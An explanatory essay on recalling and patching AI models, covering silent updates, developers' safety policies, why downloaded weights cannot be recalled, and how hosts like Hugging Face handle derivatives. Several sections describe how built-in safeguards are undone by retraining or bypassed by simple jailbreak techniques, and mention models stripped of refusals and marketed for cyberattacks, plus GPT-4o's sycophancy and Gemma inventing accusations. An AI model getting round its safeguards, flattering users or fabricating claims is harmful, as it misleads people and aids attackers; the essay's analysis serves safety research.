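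O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cause deaths. They want developers to agree in advance with customers in those industries on a substitute, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator, and to contact those customers first when something goes wrong. Refunds can compensate other customers. The developer's own losses are harder to prevent, because a customer who has to rebuild a product anyway may as well switch to a competitor. They also suggest that AI companies could form mutual insurance clubs, which shipping companies use to pool large losses, to cover part of what a company loses when it has to withdraw a model.

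### Can outsiders check that a flaw is fixed?

When a company says it has corrected a hosted model, the public mostly has to believe it. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects how a system behaves towards users and that the company does not publicly disclose. It may involve new weights, a new filter, a different system prompt or a change in which model answers which questions.

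A paper published in August 2026 scores nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions cover what an outsider can find out, such as whether the changelog mentions safety filters and how much notice customers get before a model is withdrawn. One researcher scored the answers using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The paper also applies four questions to seven hosts: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

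The developers' mean score was 44.4%. OpenAI earned the most points, 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest, 8. Six of the hosts met three of the four criteria for hosts, and Fireworks AI met two. Only two of the nine developers flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

None of the nine developers published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering through its API is the one described in its safety evaluation. All nine scored zero on this question, which matters more than the average. Most publish substantial test results, and seven give numerical safety scores, but outsiders cannot reliably connect those results to the product. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card does not specify which of these OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest because it names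 the exact version it evaluated, but outsiders still cannot check that the API serves that version.

When a company announces that it has fixed a jailbreak, a researcher can try the jailbreak again and see it fail. But she cannot tell whether the fix also covers the chatbot and the copies that other hosts run, or whether the company will quietly loosen it next month because it blocks too much harmless work. She also cannot confirm that a published success rate, such as Anthropic's figure for the classifier it added to Fable 5, was measured on the system she is using. She may not have permission to run a large test of her own, because six of the nine developers have terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that might cover such a test.

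The study measures disclosure, so a low score is not evidence that a company secretly swaps its models. The study also shows that better disclosure is possible. Replicate labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents and keeps old deployments available, so a researcher who records the code can return to exactly what she tested. For a service like ChatGPT, such a label would have to cover the filters and the system prompt as well as the weights.

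Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log any change to parts such as filters and prompts within a fixed period. A measurable drift in behaviour would require new documentation, and a large change in abilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation. They admit that companies might tune their models to whichever tests define "large". The logging rule seems the easiest to adopt, and it need not delay an emergency fix, since OpenAI could still have changed GPT-4o's prompt on the Sunday night and logged the change on Monday.

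### What companies promise in their safety policies

Leading developers have published policies on when they will hold a model back. Most of these policies concern dangers such as help with biological weapons, and much smaller harms like flattery and antisemitic posts would not normally trigger them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies, nine of which set conditions for halting deployment plans. METR describes these as commitments to stop deploying if a dangerous capability emerges before the right safeguards are ready.

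The clauses that METR quotes fit unreleased models best. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to not deploying models that reach its High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". It also requires safeguards during development for models that reach the Critical threshold. Meta's policy is that if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, "we will stop development". These clauses don't settle what a company should do if it discovers a month after launch that its model was already over the threshold when released.

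Anthropic has replaced the version of its policy that METR examined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Under an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic would also "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" in "any scenario" where a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready. This commitment could apply to a model already on sale.

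Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, is more conditional. Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Otherwise it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer.

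A company cannot delay the release of a model it has already released. "Pausing deployment" might include switching off a model that people are using, but the policy contains no explicit promise to withdraw a released model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to comply with a government order.

The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and explaining whether their benefits justify their risks. Anthropic also commits to maintaining or improving its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Between regular reports, it must publish an extra analysis if it launches a significantly more capable model, or if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The policy doesn't require an extra analysis when new evidence emerges about a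 model already on sale, so that evidence could wait for the next regular report.

Anthropic loosened its promises on the grounds that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. This argument also has some force after release, since customers of a withdrawn model can move to a competitor the same day. It is weaker against a rollback, because customers can keep using an older model from the same company.

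## Can downloaded model weights be recalled or patched?

A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and a patch reaches only the people who choose to install it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI put the previous version back on its servers, and ChatGPT's users did not have to do anything. In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a better version but would have to persuade everyone who had downloaded the original to switch.

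### Why a copy stays out of the developer's reach

Weights are ordinary files, and a copy works as well as the original. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model has 753 billion weights, according to its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*. Cornelißen (2026), in an article also titled *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum hardware requirement at 217 gigabytes, much more than an ordinary laptop has. But anyone who has downloaded the weights and owns or rents a big enough machine can run the model without anything else from Z.ai.

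The maker of a phone app can usually correct it by sending an update through an app store. Model weights are only numbers and have no such update channel. The program that runs them often comes from someone other than the developer, and it can work without an internet connection. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted that nobody can ensure every copy of a published model receives safety updates.

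In theory, a developer could encrypt the weights so that a model runs only after an authorised decryption step. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes early research on this method. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Nobody has yet demonstrated the method on a model near the frontier. It would also take away much of the independence that attracts people to open weights, because they would again depend on whoever holds the keys.

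Licences are easier to write but weaker. The licence for GLM-5.3 lets people run, modify and sell the model. Only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before they offer it to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). A rule like this can influence a large cloud company, which has a reputation and assets to lose, but it doesn't stop a criminal from running a copy on their own server.

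### What stayed available after two withdrawals

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers in Beijing published WizardLM-2, a modified version of a model by the French company Mistral. They deleted it within hours. The team apologised, saying it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for whether a model produces abusive or otherwise offensive text, Android Authority reported. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before publication, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

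404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people downloaded the model during the few hours it was available. Some of them then re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, the sites Microsoft had just removed it from, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain*.

People without suitable hardware could also use WizardLM-2 through OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers. OctoAI had put the model online at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it, and kept it available under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI also ran its own toxicity test, which it described in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Microsoft had skipped this check, and outsiders could do it only because the withdrawal had failed.

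Microsoft released WizardLM-2 without running one of its tests and had no evidence that the model was dangerous, so the episode probably did little harm. But downloaded copies would still have survived if that test had later revealed a serious problem.

Google's withdrawal of Gemma, its family of open models, was narrower from the start. On 31 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive complaining that Gemma had made up accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*).

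Google said it had never meant Gemma for consumers with factual questions. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that developers could still reach the model through the API. Anyone who had downloaded the weights still had them. On 21 November, Blackburn wrote again to complain that Google had not responded meaningfully, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025).

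This neither recalled the model nor corrected it, but it was a reasonable way to reduce the harm. The people most likely to believe an invented scandal type a question into a website and read the answer. A programmer who connects to the API or runs the weights on her own machine has more reason to know that language models make things up. Removing the easiest way to use a model protects careless users even when all the other ways remain available, though it would hardly slow down someone who wanted Gemma to invent scandals about a senator.

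### Who installs a corrected version

Suppose a clinic runs an open-weight model on its own computer to summarise patients' notes, and the model sometimes leaves out allergies. Nobody wants this accidental flaw, so the clinic will install a corrected version as soon as it hears of one and has time to test it. Now suppose the same model also gives good advice on breaking into the clinic's network. A criminal who has downloaded the model for that advice will keep the old version if the developer publishes one that refuses to give it.

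Some flaws involve an attacker but still count as accidental here, because whether a patch can work depends on whether the person who controls the copy wants the problem fixed. For example, a model that reads the clinic's email might obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message. The stranger benefits from the flaw, but the clinic runs the model and wants the fix.

Even after a developer publishes a corrected version of a model, replacing the flawed copies takes time. Suppose 10,000 installations have an accidental flaw, 30% of them never update, and each month a fifth of the others still on the old version switch. After *n* months, 3,000 + 7,000 × 0.8ⁿ installations still run the flawed version.

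| Months after the fix | Installations still running the flawed version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 8,600 |
| 3 | 6,584 |
| 6 | about 4,835 |
| 12 | about 3,481 |

The percentages are invented, but they are useful for comparing two ways to reduce the number of flawed installations. If the developer publicised the fix so well that half of the willing users switched each month instead of a fifth, about 3,109 flawed installations would remain after six months, rather than 4,835. Most of that improvement would come early, when it prevents the most harm. However fast the willing users switch, though, the number can't fall below 3,000 unless the developer also reaches the people who never update.

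Users may not install a corrected model for ordinary reasons. The person who set up the original may have left the company, or the machine may be offline on purpose. Others use a derivative without knowing which model it is based on. In early September 2026, days after Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, Hugging Face already listed 37 compressed versions of it and three retrained ones. Each is a separate set of files, so if Z.ai corrected the original, somebody would have to rebuild every derivative before its users could benefit. Tse and colleagues warn that updates to open weights work only if the developers of these later products adopt them voluntarily.

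Hugging Face also counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in the preceding month. The number of working installations could be far smaller, because one company's servers may download the same files many times. The developer does not know how many installations exist, so it cannot tell whether the first or last row of the table describes its situation.

Suppose that ten of the 10,000 installations belong to criminals who exploit the flaw. After six months, 5,165 installations have switched to the corrected version, but all ten criminals are still using the old one. By the usual measure, the share of users who have installed it, the patch is a fair success, but it has prevented none of the crimes.

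Releasing a corrected version may still deter a few future offenders if the developer also withdraws the old one. A teenager newly curious about hacking might download whatever is on the official page and give up when the model refuses to help. This depends on the old files being hard to find, but people re-uploaded WizardLM-2 almost immediately after its developer withdrew it.

### How long built-in safeguards last

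A downloaded model lacks the filters and account checks of a hosted one, so the only protection left is what the developer trained into the weights, such as refusing certain requests. Anyone who can retrain the model can try to undo that protection. Casper and colleagues point out that even harmless retraining can bring out harmful behaviour. For example, a company that adapts a model to its own legal documents may weaken the refusals without noticing.

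Researchers often measure the durability of safeguards in training steps, each of which is a small adjustment of the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. (Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, is not the O'Brien who wrote about deployment corrections.) Similarly, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained its own model, gpt-oss, to comply with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it stayed about as capable as before.

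Developers have also tried to make finished models forget dangerous knowledge, but this has not proved much more durable. Tse and colleagues conclude from the work they cite that such methods tend to hide knowledge instead of removing it. In one case, retraining on as few as ten examples broke a leading method.

The *Deep Ignorance* team therefore tried to keep the knowledge out from the beginning. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removed texts on dangerous areas of biology from some models' training data. A first filter looked for listed terms, such as "pathogen". It removed documents that had at least two of them or, in a gentler version used late in training, passed them to an AI model that judged whether the content was actually a problem. About 8% of the documents in the main training data failed the first filter. The filtering took less than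 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on these questions but just as well on unrelated subjects. More importantly, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. This was more than ten times as much retraining as was withstood by the safeguards the team had added to finished models for comparison.

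These results are the best evidence that a safeguard can survive publication, but they have three limits. First, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences the team tested stopped attackers who supplied such information and also retrained the model. Second, the models were tiny by current standards. GLM-5.3 has more than a hundred times as many weights. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. Third, the team knew which subject to keep out of the training data, but a developer can't filter for dangers it hasn't thought of.

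How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as showing that it works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and badly for narrow topics and for attitudes such as a willingness to refuse. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, because attacking a computer and defending one require such similar knowledge.

Filtering out only part of the data on a subject may achieve nothing. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose data had not been cut this way, they found no clear difference in biological ability. This isn't surprising, since a model trained on half the textbooks on a subject may still have seen most of the facts. *Deep Ignorance* used a broader filter, accepting that it would also remove many harmless documents.

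Casper and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough data and patience can eventually defeat any of these measures. The realistic aim is to make this so laborious that few people succeed. But only one skilled group may need to succeed, since it can publish its version for everyone else. Tse and colleagues add that larger models have a wider gap between what they will do with their safeguards and what they can do without them.

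### Testing for the worst case before publication

If built-in safeguards may fail and nobody can recall the weights, the developer needs to test the model it intends to publish and also find out what other people could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues tried to find this out for gpt-oss by acting as attackers.

OpenAI's staff assumed an opponent with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing power. This opponent could not build a comparable model from scratch but could retrain an existing one. The staff trained one version of gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology with web access and another to be as good as possible at hacking exercises. They never released either version.

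On OpenAI's tests, the retrained gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below "High" for both dangers, though it narrowly beat o3 on one biology test. In tests with SecureBio, an independent non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High for either danger, according to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

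OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what attackers could already download, often called the *marginal risk*. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model was already about as good as gpt-oss. OpenAI had not given those models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. OpenAI judged that the release might add a little biological capability to the world but would not advance the frontier much, and it published the weights.

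This is a much better test than counting how often the finished product refuses, but it could only measure what people knew how to do in August 2025. OpenAI can repeat the test on a hosted model whenever techniques improve, and withdraw the model if it does badly. It can also repeat the test on gpt-oss, but a bad result would come too late to affect the decision to release it. Marginal risk has another weakness as a standard, because every developer can meet it by adding only a little to what is already available, while the total added after ten releases may be large. Tse and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

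### Two weeks' delay for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying that the model's hacking abilities had developed faster than it expected. Those abilities were partly intended, since Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On a version of ExploitGym with 869 problems, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within a two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Both are built on the same base model, so all of the improvement came from later training, and a developer that tested only the base model would have missed it.

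Selected security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, and Z.ai then made it more widely available through its API. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher as saying that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

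The main benefit of the delay was that Z.ai could have kept GLM-5.3 as a hosted model permanently if the partners had found something alarming. The delay did less to protect the published version. Z.ai had described several defences: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Users who download the weights can simply leave out the screening and monitoring, but not the training, which is part of the weights.

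GLM-5.3's built-in protection does not seem to have been strong. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so they had an interest in the comparison. They also compared a model that had only its built-in refusals with a hosted service that had extra layers of defence. That might be unfair for a buyer choosing between products, but it is the right comparison for judging whether Z.ai should have published the weights, because an attacker faces this same difference. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help people who defend their systems.

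Z.ai acknowledged on X in August that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

### Cutting hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, another Chinese company, tried to limit the ability itself, and it had reason not to rely on refusals. When the US and UK governments' AI institutes tested its earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to write exploits or attack networks, according to NIST, the American standards agency. Kimi K3 was less capable at these tasks than the leading models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5.

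Its successor was going to be much better. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and said it had removed cyberattack-related material from the training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores from the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

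| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also moved its score from just above that of DeepSeek's model to just below it, so by Moonshot's own count it met its stated aim. But the cuts removed only about a sixth of the model's improvement over Kimi K3, and Moonshot published the rest. Criminals would have no reason to keep Kimi K3 to avoid this patch, because the new model solves more than twice as many of the tasks even with the material removed.

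It is also uncertain whether the reduction will last. The *Deep Ignorance* models were never trained on the forbidden texts, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Cuts at that stage cannot remove what the base had already learned. Moonshot's 81% is for the model as released. A hostile retraining like OpenAI's of gpt-oss would show how much of the 9.5-point reduction an attacker could reverse.

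Still, Moonshot trained a version without the safeguard and published scores for both versions, which few developers do. This lets outsiders see how much the safeguard achieved and judge whether it was enough.

### Green, yellow and red zones

OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot each set their own limit on acceptable danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposed a more systematic approach, in which developers open a model in stages according to its demonstrated safety and the risks of its setting. The more detailed framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in 2026 sorts models into three zones.

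| Zone | Judgement | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if people strip out the safeguards or retrain the model for harm. | Publish the weights, with documentation and basic safety practices, and watch for reports of harm. |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and by the platforms that host the model. | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, restrict downloads to approved users, or offer the model through an API while deciding about the weights. |
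| Red | The model has crossed a line that makes the risk unacceptable. | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again. |

Tse and colleagues want developers to set the limits lower for open weights than for hosted models. A hosted model with a certain level of hacking skill may be tolerable because its operator can watch for abuse and block accounts. An open-weight model with the same skill is available to everyone at once, including people who can modify it.

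They also make the developer's judgement depend on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could get out of it, and how well society can withstand the result. A model can therefore become more dangerous after publication even though its weights stay the same. For example, someone may find a better way to retrain it, or may connect it to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. It can also become less dangerous if software companies repair the flaws that it is good at exploiting.

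The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. Many of its measures work only until the weights are public, so a staged release must eventually end in either full publication or a decision to keep the model closed. Restricted downloads last longer but depend on every approved user keeping the files private. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release, which fits a little awkwardly with their argument that an open model's remaining risk depends largely on whether its safety training survives retraining. If simple techniques get past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time without any retraining, Z.ai could justify the release only on the grounds that the model's full hacking ability was acceptable in anyone's hands, or that the benefit to defenders outweighed the risk.

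If anyone later concludes that a published model belongs in the red zone, Tse and colleagues advise that "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses". Elsewhere in the framework, they describe what these could include. Developers can look for signs of misuse on their own hosted services to infer what people may be doing with downloaded copies. They can also warn one another and try to trace the dangerous model's derivatives, although a determined person can often remove the marks that identify them. Banks, hospitals and other likely targets can strengthen their defences.

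These measures are sensible, but most of them make an attack easier to notice or survive and leave the attacker's copy as capable as before. They also require many organisations to act, and the framework leaves open who is responsible when somebody modifies a published model for harm. A developer can at least prepare by deciding before publication whom it would warn and who would remove its official files. After publication, according to Tse and colleagues, the platforms that distribute the weights and the companies that run the model have the main remaining means of control.

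## What can model hosts and distributors do?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it relies on other companies to limit their spread. Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, a Chinese site set up by Alibaba, store model files for people to download. Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Together AI run models on servers and let customers use them over a network. Some companies do both. Hugging Face, for example, also offers a chatbot.

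| Measure | Site that stores weights for download | Company that runs models |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a model | New downloads from that site stop. Existing copies keep working. | All use through that company stops. |
| Require identification or acceptance of terms | This affects only people who have not yet downloaded the files. | The company can demand it from existing customers too. |
| Add a warning | People who visit the model's page see it. | The company can show it to every customer. |
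| Notify past users | The site or developer needs to have collected contact details. | The company can write to every account holder. |
| Suspend a customer | The person can't upload or download through that account. | The person can't use the model through that account. |
| Retire a version | The old files become harder to find. | The old version stops answering on a set date. |

### Measures short of removal

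When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers showing it less prominently, asking the owner to make it private, disabling access to it, or "gating" it. To download a gated model, people have to log in and accept the owner's conditions, and some owners also approve each request by hand.

None of the four measures involves contacting people who already have the files. Often nobody could contact them, because anyone can download an ungated model without an account. The owner of a gated model receives each downloader's username and email address, so a developer that later discovered a flaw could warn them. This is a good reason to gate a model even if the developer intends to approve everyone. A warning would help a clinic whose model leaves allergies out of patients' notes, unless the clinic got its copy from someone else.

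Warnings work best when the reader is the person at risk. Some model files contain malicious code that can damage the downloader's computer. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, explains that the security company Protect AI scans models on the site and that users can see the results before they download. Someone who learns that a file contains malicious code will probably not download it. But a notice that a model is unusually good at breaking into networks might attract people who want to break into them.

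### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face has long preferred to let users and uploaders settle problems between themselves. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) described the company's approach as "intervening only when necessary". The company's current rules date from April 2025, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Hugging Face can remove content, disable access to it, or suspend or close the uploader's account. Uploaders who disagree can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body.

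ConductAtlas quotes the policy as banning content designed to disrupt, damage or gain unauthorised access to computer systems, and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. These rules are easy to apply to a virus but harder to apply to a language model, which may write a virus for one person and explain to another how to remove one.

GitHub gives such dual-use material more protection than Hugging Face does. It allows people to post malware and working attacks for research because it believes publishing them benefits the security community overall. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict a particular item to disrupt an ongoing attack. It also bans direct support for unlawful attacks that are causing technical harm, if the material had no dual-use purpose before the abuse. GitHub's approach therefore depends more on whether an attack is happening, while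 Hugging Face's depends more on what the uploader designed the content to do.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a derivative of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose uploader had stripped out the safeguards and openly marketed it for cyberattacks. But Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same person still had another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards on the site in November. Users had to accept conditions before they could download the files. By the uploader's own tests, that version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other uploaders were also still advertising models for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

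One possible explanation is that the company acts on the cases it happens to notice. It had left other clear violations online. In December 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, although the policy forbids them.

### Should models without safeguards stay online?

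Most models without safeguards are not marketed for attacks. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels that mean someone has removed their safeguards. This was a tiny part of the site, which already had over 2.1 million public model repositories in October 2025. The count is a poor measure of the danger because it includes only models that their uploaders labelled, and it gives a small, outdated model the same weight as a derivative of GLM-5.3.

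Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering finished versions to everyone is different. George Kurtz, who runs the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, called these models "certainly problematic". He has a commercial interest in the public taking the threat seriously, but tests also provide evidence of it. Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn known browser flaws into working attacks in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after they removed its safeguards.

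The developer of a tool that removes safeguards, however, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Someone who wants a model to answer every question isn't necessarily planning a crime. For instance, a security team may need a working attack to test its own network, and a novelist may want a model that won't refuse to write a murder. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, said he felt "a bit torn".

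Removing the safeguards is also fairly cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing power. A criminal gang can afford that, but a teenager probably can't and may not know how to do it, so Woodward is right to distinguish between making such a model and finding one ready-made.

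The committees also cite public reports that an attacker breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 with an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These reports make the danger from freely available models more than theoretical, but they are weaker evidence for removing the 6,500 models, because an attacker may get what they need from an ordinary model and a tool built around it.

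A ban that depends on marketing is easy to avoid, because the uploader can change the description without changing the weights. When GitHub judges whether an AI tool breaks its rules on sexual abuse and extremism, it looks at both how the project is configured and how its owner markets it. For hacking, a site could also consider what the original model can do. It might leave up thousands of weak models and remove or restrict access to the few derivatives whose abilities would be useful to an attacker. Someone would have to test the models, but far fewer than 6,500 of them.

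### What removal achieves when other copies exist

In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people. It gave uploaders short notice before removing their models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. The notice was considerate to uploaders, but it also gave everyone time to copy the models.

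Advance notice of a removal is therefore a bad idea when the files themselves are dangerous. Hugging Face's rules don't guarantee notice. ConductAtlas treats this as a risk for businesses that depend on a model on the site, and advises them to plan for losing access. A business can protect itself by keeping its own copy of the files. A site should surprise such a business if the alternative is giving attackers a week to download a dangerous model.

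Removal mostly affects casual users, many of whom will lose interest if the model isn't on a well-known site. Even unranking a model, which ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* describes, could reduce casual use, since people are less likely to download a model they don't come across. A site that removes a model also has to watch for new copies. It can automatically recognise an identical file, but a slightly retrained version is a different file and may have a different name.

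Removing a model from a hosting site may not stop a determined user, who might already have a copy or know a forum where someone will share one. If the site removed only a modified version, the user can also download the original and remove its safeguards. Hugging Face's October removal could do little to prevent this, because Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 was still public.

People who want to attack someone but have few skills fall between these groups. They might search for hours but be unable to modify a model themselves, so removal can hinder them if nobody offers a ready-made version elsewhere. File size helps a little, because a large language model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and is expensive to offer to the public. Many image models, however, fit easily on a laptop, so volunteers can store thousands of them.

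*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues instead that closing access to open-weight models, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are less visible and harder to govern. This is partly right, because researchers can count the models on Hugging Face, test them and tell the company about the worst, which they can't do in a private chat group. But only determined users will follow a model into such a group. If most casual users give up, removal may still be worth the loss of visibility.

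### Whether licence terms survive in derivatives

A developer's licence may not restrain people who use modified versions of its model, because they may never see the terms. Suppose the licence forbids surveillance. A second company retrains the model on legal documents, a hobbyist compresses the result, and a third company builds a product with it. The product inherits abilities from the original model, but its makers will know about the ban only if the second company and the hobbyist both passed it on.

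In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected information on 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified more than a million links between models and their derivatives. They then traced the descendants of 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses.

The share of descendants that still showed such a restriction halved every 1.31 modification steps. At that rate, only about a fifth would still show it after three steps. After one step, an outsider could tell from public documents which terms applied for only 38% of models. That share sometimes rose above half in the next three steps, then fell to 26% after six steps and 9% after seven.

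Licence restrictions persist better in ordinary software than in models. When Xu and colleagues tracked strict licences through Python software packages, the average strictness fell by more than half in two steps but then levelled off. A software package normally lists the packages it needs in a machine-readable form, while model weights don't include a record of which models they were derived from, so that information is lost unless someone records it again.

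Xu and colleagues simulated two ways for a site to handle models with missing licence terms. In the first, these models inherit terms from their ancestors. This made no difference when the site applied it to fewer than half of them, partly because many had no ancestor with clear terms. In the second, the site also assigns a restrictive licence to any model it checks that has no licensed ancestor. When the site applied this rule to three quarters of the models with missing terms, it took about 20 steps on average, rather than seven, for at least 80% of descendants to become impossible to judge, though the result varied widely between simulations. A site that wants useful labels should therefore require a licence for every upload, not just copy the terms it can find.

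Licences are also lost when people build applications from models. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for AI, which may prohibit uses such as surveillance, survived in only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. The study recommends that developers who need others to obey their terms also use contracts or gated access.

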